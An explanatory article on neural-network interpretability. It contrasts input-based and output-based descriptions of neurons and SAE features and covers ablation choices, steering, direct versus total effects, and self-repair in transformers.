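# Output-based explanations of neurons: describing what a neuron does to a network's output

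## Two questions about a neuron: what makes it fire, and what it does

One branch of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks) tries to describe what single parts of a network contribute, usually in a sentence of plain English. An input-based explanation describes which inputs give a part of the network a high or low activation, as in "this neuron fires on the names of cities". An output-based explanation describes how changing that activation changes the network's final output, as in "raising this neuron makes the names of cities more likely as the next word". The two explanations agree for some neurons but differ for many others. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) notes that most published explanations are input-based, and leaves output-based ones out of its analysis.

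### Neurons, layers and logits

A network is a stack of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a matrix of weights learned in training, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron is one entry in the resulting vector. Its value on a given input is its activation, and the neuron "fires" when that value is high.

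Transformer language models, such as the GPT series, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, while feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons, process each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The 12-layer GPT-2 has a residual stream of 768 numbers and 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer, or roughly 36,000 neurons in all (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*).

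After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). Each row yields one score, the token's logit. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which turns the scores into probabilities.

As an example of how a neuron can affect this last step, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and after "The two firms began a bidding" the logits are 1 for "war", 2 for "process" and 0 for "cat". The probabilities are then about 24%, 67% and 9%. If a neuron fires and the vector it adds to the residual stream raises the logit of "war" by 2, the probability of "war" rises to about 71%. The probability of "process" falls to about 26%, even though its logit is unchanged.

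Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron fires on several unrelated things, so no short description fits it. One response is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It learns to rebuild those activations from a long list of new units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each of these units, called an SAE feature, has a single activation on each token and contributes a fixed vector in proportion to that activation. A feed-forward neuron does the same, so the same questions apply to both, and we can call anything of this kind a "unit". Oikarinen and colleagues use the word in much this way, for any smaller part of a network that could have a meaning of its own and whose activation is a single number. This excludes larger components such as attention heads. It is not settled that SAE features are much better units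 to study than neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that plain neurons are nearly as interpretable.

### The feature behind "trade war"

Input-based and output-based explanations of the same feature can differ. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When the feature is active, the model's output shifts towards the concept of war. Together, these descriptions show that the feature promotes "war" in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". A reader would expect the feature to produce talk of markets if given only the input description, or to fire on battles if given only the output description.

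A blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, adds a publicly viewable example, feature 5635 in a layer-19 SAE for Google's small open model Gemma-2 2B. The words that activate it most are "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening". In the output, it raises the probability of the tokens "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". So it fires on events and promotes the time expressions that go with them, as in "election year".

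Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions of 100 SAE features of Gemma-2 by hand. In 41% of cases the descriptions matched, so one description answered both questions. In 23% they covered different but compatible aspects of the feature, as with the election feature. In another 23% the output description was a broader concept than the one in the activating texts. The remaining 13% had no visible relation. For example, one feature fired on mentions of notable places, organisations and events, while its output tokens suggested self-reflection and generalisation. The comparison covered one model, relied on one round of manual sorting, and considered only descriptions that had passed a test on the input side and another on the output side. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to units in general, many of which have no good description of either sort.

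### How research came to ask the second question

The early automated methods explained neurons only by the inputs that activate them. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017 for image classifiers, used images with labels for what each region shows. For each unit, it compared the regions where the unit was highly active with the regions that carried a given label, and divided the area of overlap by the total area they covered. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this score with six pictures (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo) and a neuron that fires on the first three. The label "dog" scores 0.67, "animal" scores 0.5 and "pet" scores 1. The method finds the right label without checking what the network does with the neuron's activation.

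Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the team ran 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 XL, took the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly, and had GPT-4 write a short explanation from them. Given only that explanation and a test text, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

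In an announcement under the same title, OpenAI reported explanations for all 307,200 neurons, but only a little over 1,000 of those explanations scored 0.8 or better. Polysemantic neurons were one suspected cause of the low scores. When the team searched for weighted combinations of neurons that were easier to explain, the average score in one layer rose from 0.147 to 0.718, although the search had optimised that same score.

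Bills and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged that their explanations leave out what a neuron does. They give the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences. The input-based explanation would be the same in both cases and would score perfectly. The team also devised a stricter score, which replaces the real activations with the guessed ones and checks whether the network's output stays the same, but it took a lot of compute and they relied mostly on correlation. Even the stricter score tests only a claim about when the neuron fires, and the explanation still doesn't describe what the neuron contributes to the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found "little to no causal efficacy" in even the most confident of these explanations.

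Researchers studying image generators had taken up the second question earlier. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks, which turn a list of random numbers into a picture. They treated each channel, a grid of activations laid over the image, as a unit. They first looked for units whose active regions matched, say, the trees in the generated picture. But a unit that correlates with an object "might not actually cause that output", so they then intervened. They regenerated the picture twice, first with a set of units forced to zero and then with the same units forced to a fixed high value. The average causal effect of those units on trees is the difference in the amount of tree between the two pictures, averaged over many images and positions.

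In a network that generates images of conference rooms, turning off 20 units out of 512 removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the units chosen. Tables and chairs only shrank, perhaps because the generator had not learned to produce conference rooms without chairs. Turning off 20 units associated with visual glitches improved the images. A standard measure of distance from real photographs fell from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas turning off 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17.

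In the experiment with doors, forcing on the units for doors added a door to a building, in a size and style that suited the building. The same intervention on a patch of sky or a tree produced nothing, because later layers cancelled it. So "this unit makes doors" is true only in some contexts, and an output-based explanation has to fix the state of the rest of the network to have a definite meaning. The formal definition of an output function is meant to do this.

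For language models, the idea that each neuron has two separate sides goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

$$FF(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the layer's input vector, $f$ is the nonlinearity, and the sum runs over the neurons. Each neuron $i$ has a key $\mathbf{k}_i$, its input weights, and a value $\mathbf{v}_i$, its output weights. A closer match between $\mathbf{x}$ and the key gives a higher activation $f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)$, so the neuron adds more of its value vector to the residual stream. The key determines when the neuron fires and the value determines what it writes, but the formula doesn't require these separate weights to concern the same subject.

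Geva and colleagues looked at both sides in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Annotators read the 25 text fragments that most activated each of 160 sampled keys and found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key's fragments mentioned television shows, and another's ended in a range of times. To read the value side, the researchers multiplied the value vector by the model's output matrix, a method called vocabulary projection, and took the top token. The two sides sometimes match. The top output token for one neuron in layer 15 is "part", which is also the next word in 92% of the 50 fragments that activate the neuron most, such as "owing in large".

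That neuron is unusual. In layers 1 to 10, the value's top token almost never matched the word that followed the key's strongest trigger. In higher layers, it matched in at most 3.5% of neurons. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link between key and value is real. But matching one exact token is a strict test, and the figures for the lower layers may reflect a flaw in the reading method, which assumes that early layers encode tokens the same way as late ones. These results therefore support only the modest conclusion that knowing a neuron's key does not directly reveal its value.

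### Information that a network has and information that it uses

A neuron's activation can reliably track an attribute without affecting the network's output. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) distinguishes information that individual neurons encode from information that the model uses. A set of neurons encodes information about an attribute if a probe, a small classifier trained on their activations, can recover it. The model uses that information if modifying those neurons changes its predictions about the attribute without affecting other things.

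Researchers studied grammatical attributes such as number and gender in nine languages, using a multilingual version of the language model BERT. They ranked the 768 neurons of a layer by their importance for each attribute in three ways. Two rankings came from probes. The third, cruder ranking compared a neuron's average activation across the values of an attribute, for instance on singular and on plural words. It was not the best at selecting neurons from which a probe could read the attribute. But when the researchers changed the selected neurons, those chosen by this ranking affected the model's predictions more than those chosen by either probe. The information that the neurons encoded overlapped with the information that the model used, but the best neurons for reading an attribute were not the best ones for altering it.

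Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) prove a related lemma in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*. They show that a ReLU network can treat two kinds of input as distinct features only if a flat boundary cleanly separates their activations at some layer, but that this separation is not sufficient. A later layer may erase the difference because its weights are zero, or because it adds a negative constant so large that ReLU returns zero for everything. For example, if a neuron's activation is 5 for one kind of input and 1 for the other, and the only neuron downstream computes ReLU($a - 10$), both kinds reach the output as 0. Walker and colleagues use the word "feature" only for a characteristic that the network extracts and that influences its behaviour. They call a characteristic spurious if the network extracts it but it doesn't influence behaviour.

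The necessity half of the proof is weaker, because it assumes that a single neuron splits the two groups, when a combination of several might do so instead. Output-based explanation needs only the other half, which uses a deliberately extreme layer to show what can happen. It doesn't show how often trained networks do anything similar. The evidence that the gap exists in a real model comes from Antverg and Belinkov.

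### Where the difference matters

People who steer a model change a unit's activation to push the generated text towards a concept, and they usually pick the unit by its label. A label based on activating inputs can mislead them. For example, amplifying the "business competition" feature produces text about war. Labels based on a unit's effect on the output are better suited to steering. Geva and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, increased the weight of ten neurons' contributions in GPT-2 and cut the toxicity of its text by almost 50%. Sometimes an output-based label is also the only kind available. In some SAEs for Gemma-2, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of features were "dead", meaning that no text in the reference dataset activated them, so they could not be described from their inputs.

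Circuit analysis traces how units pass information to one another to produce a behaviour. It requires knowing both what makes each unit fire and what the unit does, because each link in a circuit connects one unit's output to what a later unit responds to. The full-stop neuron belongs to a different circuit depending on whether it triggers capital letters or counts sentences.

Editing a model, for example to remove a piece of knowledge or an unwanted behavior, can have no effect or the opposite of the intended one. Switching off a unit that encodes a fact does nothing if later layers never use that unit. In the blog version of their paper, Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature that fires on dangerous requests, such as one for instructions to build a bomb, and promotes refusal. Its input-based label might be "requests for help with weapons". An engineer who relied on that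 label and switched the feature off to make the model safer would make it less likely to refuse such requests.

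## Defining the output function: what is varied, what is held fixed, what is measured

Saying that a feature promotes refusal leaves out how far its activation is moved, on which prompts, and what the rest of the network does while it moves. The same feature can look strong or weak depending on these details. Oikarinen and colleagues give a definition that makes them precise, but it is in an appendix, outside their main framework and its sanity checks.

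### One function for inputs, another for outputs

Take a network $f$ with $L$ layers and a unit $k$ in layer $l$. Oikarinen and colleagues cut the network in two just after that layer. The lower part, $f^{0:l}$, runs from the input (layer 0) up to layer $l$, and the upper part, $f^{l+1:L}$, runs from there to the final output. On an input $x$, the lower part gives unit $k$ the activation $f_k^{0:l}(x)$. It gives the other units of the layer the activations $f_{\neg k}^{0:l}(x)$, where $\neg k$ means "not $k$". The upper part takes both:

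$$f(x) = f^{l+1:L}\big(f_k^{0:l}(x),\; f_{\neg k}^{0:l}(x)\big)$$

An input-based explanation approximates, in words, the function that turns an input into the unit's activation:

$$x \to f_k^{0:l}(x)$$

An output-based explanation approximates the output function:

$$z \to f^{l+1:L}\big(z,\; f_{\neg k}^{0:l}(x)\big)$$

Here $z$ is a number that the experimenter puts in place of the unit's own activation.

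The other units of layer $l$ keep the values they had on $x$, whatever $z$ is. The layers above run again with the new value, so the output function includes their response, even if it offsets the change (self-repair). The function also depends on $x$, so a unit has a separate curve for each input. Each curve passes through the network's ordinary output where $z$ equals the unit's original activation on $x$.

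In a transformer, the residual stream carries the outputs of earlier layers past the feed-forward neurons, so the next layer receives more than the activations of one layer's neurons. For the formula to hold, $f_{\neg k}^{0:l}(x)$ must also include the residual stream.

Oikarinen and colleagues regard a neuron's input and output functions as different problems that may need different methods, and they think an ideal explanation would cover both. Researchers can trace the input function by running the model on text and recording activations, but to trace the output function they have to overwrite an activation, often with a value that the unit would never have had on that input.

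### A worked example with two units

Suppose a layer has two units with activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the rest of the network computes

$$y = 0.5\,z_1 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 2)$$

Unit 1 always adds a little to the output, and it adds much more once the two activations sum to more than 2. Take two inputs on which $z_1$ is 1. On input A, $z_2$ is 0, so $y$ is 0.5. On input B, $z_2$ is 2, so $y$ is 2.5. Three common ways to measure what unit 1 does are to take the slope of the curve at its present activation, set the activation to zero, or clamp (fix) it at a high value such as 4.

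| | Slope at $z_1 = 1$ | Change in $y$ when $z_1$ is set to 0 | Change in $y$ when $z_1$ is set to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A ($z_2 = 0$) | 0.5 | −0.5 | +5.5 |
| Input B ($z_2 = 2$) | 2.5 | −2.5 | +7.5 |
| Average | 1.5 | −1.5 | +6.5 |

On input B the curve is a straight line from zero upwards, so the three measurements agree on 2.5 per unit of activation. On input A the curve bends at $z_1 = 2$. The slope and the ablation both depend only on the shallow part below the bend, so the unit appears weak. Extrapolating the slope gives an increase of 1.5 for a rise of 3, but the actual increase is 5.5. The unit's effect on B is therefore five times its effect on A when measured by ablation, but less than one and a half times when measured by clamping. All of these figures are correct, and they differ because each describes a different stretch of the curve.

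The average ablation effect of 1.5 in the bottom row matches the effect on neither input, and it hides that unit 1's effect depends on unit 2, which is the most useful fact about it. Averaging is more misleading when the effects have opposite signs. A unit that raises a token's logit by 2 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero, the same as a unit that does nothing.

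### Which value to put in

Zero is the simplest replacement value, and it makes sense for a ReLU neuron or an SAE feature because these units are at zero whenever they are inactive. It is harder to justify for other units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model, with no reason to be a neutral state. For example, if a neuron's activation stays between 4 and 6, later layers may rely on it as a constant of about 5, and setting it to zero removes that constant along with the variation around it.

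The usual alternative to zero ablation is mean ablation, which replaces the unit's activation with its average over some reference set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits an activation into this average and the deviation from it on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If the neuron above is at 5.5, zero ablation subtracts 5.5 and mean ablation subtracts 0.5. The study used zero ablation because mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another in pilot runs. It therefore treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both methods and found zero ablation too aggressive, because the researchers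 had to keep more of the model to preserve its performance on a task. Their explanation is that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones into unfamiliar states.

A mean can itself be a value that the unit never takes. Suppose unit 1 in the example is at 0 on seven reference texts and at 4 on an eighth. Its mean is 0.5, and substituting that value on input A lowers $y$ by 0.25. Resample ablation instead substitutes one of the eight real values, drawn at random. On input A, a 0 lowers $y$ by 0.5 and a 4 raises it by 5.5. Since seven of the eight values are 0, the average change is a rise of 0.25, so the two methods give effects in opposite directions. Resample ablation uses only values the unit really takes, but it needs many draws to give a stable average.

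Counterfactual ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its value on a matched input, such as the same sentence with the names changed. This isolates one piece of information while keeping most of the sentence the same, but someone has to construct the matched inputs, and for many behaviours there is no obvious way to do that.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the methods differ so much. Replacing an activation can hurt the model in two ways. One is deletion: the information about $x$ is gone. The other, which they call spoofing, is that the new value carries information of its own. It may make the model treat $x$ as some other input, or it may contradict what the other units carry and produce a state that never came up in training. To keep spoofing small they search for the constant that does the least damage. If $\mathcal{M}(X)$ is the model's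 normal output and $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a)$ is its output with component $\mathcal{A}$ set to $a$ and everything else held fixed, the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that grows as the two outputs move apart. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average. A random replacement only mixes constants, and no mixture beats the best of them.

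They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So at the median, most of the damage from the ordinary methods was due to spoofing. The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so the shares for single neurons could be quite different. Optimal ablation measures only how much the model's performance depends on a component, not what the component pushes the output towards, and it requires a separate search for each component.

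Gradients take far less compute, because a single backward pass gives the slope for every unit in the network. Li and Janson call them inherently local, even when averaged over many inputs, and input A shows the problem. A high clamp is the natural choice for steering, because it is the intervention the user will make later. It also works on inputs where the unit is silent, and for dead features its effect is the only thing to measure. Mean or resample ablation is better for claims about what the unit contributes to ordinary text. When several runs per input are feasible, it is worth trying several values of $z$ and looking at the shape of the curve.

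### Token positions and output scores

A unit in a language model has an activation on every token, so the experimenter must also decide at which positions to set it to $z$. Changing the activation at one position keeps $z$ a single number, as in the definition. The change affects the prediction at that position and, through attention, predictions at later ones. Changing the activation at every position is closer to how people steer models, but the output then depends on the activations at all those positions, and it is harder to tell which of them mattered.

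In a method called TokenChange, Gur-Arieh and colleagues run 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each with a feature clamped, and average the change in every vocabulary token's logit over all positions and prompts. The feature would have fired by itself at few of these roughly one thousand positions, so the result describes what it does when forced on in arbitrary text. A feature that promotes "war" only after words like "trade" or "bidding" would look weaker than it is.

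The output also needs a score. Logits are convenient because adding a vector to the final residual stream changes them in an almost additive way, but they can change without affecting the probabilities, as when every logit rises by 1. To avoid this, researchers often use the difference between two logits, such as "he" minus "she". The model samples from probabilities, but how much a probability changes depends heavily on its starting value. In the earlier "bidding war" example, a rise of 2 in the logit of "war" nearly tripled its probability, while the same rise would only take a token from 99% to 99.9%.

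Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution before and after the change:

$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

With $P$ as the original distribution and $Q$ as the new one, the KL divergence in the "bidding war" example is about 0.45. KL divergence is useful for setting the size of an intervention but not for describing its content, because two units that promote quite different words can have the same KL divergence. For an image classifier, the natural scores are the logit of one class, the accuracy, or the loss (a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label).

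### Which inputs to measure on

Many studies look only at the inputs that activate a unit most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect those inputs account for. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier, and set each of its channels to zero in turn while it classified the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set. For each photograph they recorded the change in accuracy and the change in loss, each as a fraction of the model's total, and averaged the two into a single number, the channel's impact $I_k$. Then they ranked the photographs by how strongly the channel responded and computed the share of the impact that came from the top of the ranking:

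$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{\text{top } \beta} |I_k|}{\sum_{\text{all}} |I_k|}$$

If every photograph mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact.

| Photographs counted | First layer | Last block of layers | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15) | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| Top 0.2% (100) | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| Top 2% | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
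| Top 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

Individually, the strongest photographs matter more than the others, and the top 100 account for nearly eight times their proportional share of what the channel does. But they are so few that an explanation built on the top 15, as in one well-known method, covers about 0.25% of what the channel does.

The measure adds up the size of each impact regardless of sign, so small changes in the loss over tens of thousands of photographs can produce a large total even if the channel has no consistent role. It also tracks only the correct label, so a channel that moves probability from one wrong label to another usually goes undetected. The measurements come from one model under zero ablation. Even so, the top of the ranking is a poor sample for judging a unit's typical effect.

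Photographs that activate a channel less strongly can also show something different. Channel 136 in the last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a channel as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted over the whole range of activations. They score a description by adapting the stricter test of Bills and colleagues, with the change in loss under mean ablation as the baseline. A perfect description scores 1, and one no better than always guessing the mean scores 0. On the last block, three earlier methods averaged between 0.014 and 0.022, and the best version of Oikarinen and Weng's method reached 0.073. That is a clear improvement, but it leaves nearly all of the channels' effect on the loss unexplained.

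### Where practice departs from the definition

The output function describes one pass through the network on a fixed input. When a steered model writes text, only the first new token comes from such a pass. That token then joins the input, and if it differs from what the model would otherwise have written, the other units of the layer change too. For example, if clamping a feature makes the model write "army", later sentences about soldiers come partly from the clamp and partly from the word "army", which would have led to soldiers even without the clamp. Gur-Arieh and colleagues test their descriptions on text generated this way, with the feature clamped at every position while the model writes up to 25 tokens. If the question is whether a feature is good for steering, the measurement should include the influence of earlier generated tokens. To exclude it, one can feed the same continuation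 to the clamped and unclamped models and compare their logits token by token. The other units of the layer then have the same values in both runs, because the clamp affects only what the network computes after that layer.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) introduce a different problem because they rebuild a layer's state only approximately. The true state is the sum of the features' contributions plus a reconstruction error. Some implementations clamp a feature and pass only the decoder's output to the next layer, which drops the error. Suppose that in some direction the true state is 10, of which the features supply 8 and the error 2, and that the feature under study supplies 3 of the 8. Setting it to zero should leave 7, but the decoder outputs 5, so 2 of the apparent drop of 5 comes from the missing error. That part would appear even if the experimenter clamped the feature at the value it already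 had, so the curve no longer passes through the model's normal output. Experimenters can avoid this by adding only the change in the feature's contribution to the original state, or by comparing against an unclamped reconstruction. The error is not always small enough to ignore. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap between SAE reconstructions and the natural states of a transformer layer than between two samples of natural states.

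Very large clamps take the network outside the range on which it was trained. Grant and colleagues point to experiments that multiplied features by up to 15. Gur-Arieh and colleagues limit this by choosing clamp values that produce a target KL divergence in the next-token prediction, 0.25 or 0.5 on average over their prompts. When they tried targets of 0.5 and 1 on 800 features, the scores were similar but the text became more degenerate. Each target gives one positive and one negative clamp value. The SAE features they studied never have negative activations, so the negative value puts a feature in a state that the SAE could not produce.

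Even a modest value can create an unnatural state when the other units are held fixed. Grant and colleagues prove this with a simple example. Suppose that the natural states of a two-unit layer fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural states. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the disc, even though each coordinate is ordinary on its own. The same thing happens with almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the units' axes. The deviation is harmful if it switches on a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, but not if the next layer's weights cancel it, leaving the output unchanged.

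Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test for the harmful case. They planted extra pathways in four language models, with thresholds just above anything the test prompts could reach, so the models answered those prompts as before. They then switched the pathways off to see which interventions had depended on them. An edited state's distance from natural states didn't work as a warning sign. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that had succeeded through a planted pathway. The hardest pathways to detect kept every neuron within its natural range, so only the combination was unusual.

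It is less clear how often this happens in models that nobody has tampered with. In ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% on one grammar task, but only when they deliberately steered the search away from the genuine signal. We can infer little from these rates about clamping a single unit, because the interventions changed whole residual-stream vectors and the check can miss unusual combinations. A simple precaution is to measure at several values up to the highest activation seen on ordinary text. An effect that appears only beyond that point may still be useful for steering, but it is weak evidence about what the unit normally does.

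## Direct, second-order and total effects: choosing which path to the output to explain

A unit's output function combines its effects along every path to the output. When an experimenter changes the unit's activation, part of the effect reaches the output directly, part goes through later attention layers, and part goes through later neurons. A description can cover one of these paths or all of them, and the resulting descriptions of the same unit can differ considerably.

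### Three effects of one change

Suppose a feed-forward neuron in a transformer has activation $a$ on some token and output weights $\mathbf{w}$, so it adds $a\mathbf{w}$ to that token's residual stream. An experimenter then changes $a$.

The direct effect is the part of the change in the output that travels through the residual stream without passing through any later layer. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the change in output when the unit takes its new value and every other part of the network keeps its old one. In a language model, this amounts to multiplying the change in $a\mathbf{w}$ by the unembedding matrix, which is why we can use vocabulary projection to read it from the weights. A neuron has a direct effect only on the prediction at its own token, because only attention moves information between tokens.

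The second-order effect covers the paths from a neuron to the output that each pass through one later attention layer. Each attention head in that layer weights each token by comparing a query vector from the receiving token with a key vector from the token it might copy from. The head then multiplies each token's vector by a fixed matrix (the value pathway) and adds the weighted sum of the results to the receiving token. If the attention weights stay at their original values, this copying is linear, so the neuron's share of what each head copies is easy to separate from the rest. The second-order effect is the sum of these shares' direct contributions to the output, over all later attention layers.

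The total effect is the whole change in output when everything after the neuron runs again, including the attention weights, the later neurons and the normalisation steps. Ablation and clamping measure this effect. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, call it the "indirect effect", whereas McGrath and colleagues use "indirect effect" for everything except the direct path.

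Which effect is informative depends partly on depth. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers of a language model had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the effects of the last layers were almost entirely direct. The direct effect takes little compute to calculate and is a reasonable choice near the end of a network, but it is a poor choice near the beginning. The total effect is the right choice for predicting what an intervention will do, because an intervention affects the output through every path. The second-order effect is useful for units that act mainly through attention, which carries their output to another token.

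### Self-repair

The total effect has a weakness as a measure of what a unit contributes: later components may react to the change and offset it. Take a unit with activation $z$ in a network that computes

$$y = 0.5\,z + 0.4\,\text{ReLU}(1 - z)$$

The first term is the unit's direct effect. The second is a backup component that contributes nothing when $z$ is 1 and contributes more as $z$ falls. Lowering $z$ from 1 to 0 removes a direct effect of 0.5, but the backup adds 0.4, so $y$ falls by only 0.1. An experimenter who looked only at the ablation would conclude that the unit hardly matters.

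A different mechanism, erasure, gives the same ablation result. Suppose that a later component always subtracts $0.4z$, so that $y = 0.5z - 0.4z$. The later component cancels most of what the unit writes, and ablating the unit also removes this cancellation.

| | $y$ at $z = 1$ | Change when $z$ is set to 0 | Change when $z$ is set to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction: $0.5z$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
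| Backup: $0.5z + 0.4\,\text{ReLU}(1 - z)$ | 0.5 | −0.1 | +1.5 |
| Erasure: $0.5z - 0.4z$ | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

Ablating a unit has little effect if other components compensate for its loss (backup) or if later components already remove its output (erasure), so ablation alone can't be used to distinguish the two. The difference matters a lot for steering, because turning up a unit has its full effect when the unit has a backup but only a weak one when its output is erased.

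McGrath and colleagues found both mechanisms in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport a person plays, and applied resample ablation to one layer at a time. They expected each layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, since ablating a layer should also damage whatever depends on it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top token, lowered it less.

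These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. When layer 23 of 32 was removed, a linear fit on the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. The model had learned these backups without dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and that had been an earlier guess at their cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, a less drastic change than removing a whole attention layer, and used a million tokens of ordinary training text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In several model families, many heads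 in later layers showed incomplete self-repair on average. On individual tokens, self-repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's whole direct effect, in which case the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair comes from LayerNorm and needs no backup. Before the unembedding step, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor shrinks and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and the removed head supplied 0.5 of it. If the rest grows by 2%, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, and the drop is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They set negative values to zero before averaging, which raises the estimate, and they advise treating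 it as a rough indication.

Much of the remaining repair came from a few neurons in the last feed-forward layer. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most restored 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The repairing neurons were often erasing neurons, which had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less once the head was removed. Different neurons did the repair on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens. Such neurons are hard to describe because an erasing neuron may respond to what the model is about to predict rather than to anything in the text. McGrath and colleagues warn that it may have no clear meaning in terms of the input.

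Attention heads can erase too. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small's name-completion task to two heads that suppress tokens the model is already predicting. Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on the same task, the one with Mary, John and the store.

### Backup or erasure?

Two papers from 2026 disagree about which mechanism usually causes self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats self-repair as backup. In the name task, three heads copy the correct name to the output, but removing all three changes the correct name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits out of 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. To find backups, Gong and colleagues rank every head by how much its ablation effect grows once the three main heads are removed.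 This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

They also prove that such methods can fail completely, because a backup that is fully dormant in the intact model can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a unit that never does anything. So describing a unit as having no effect is safe only for the network state in which it was measured.

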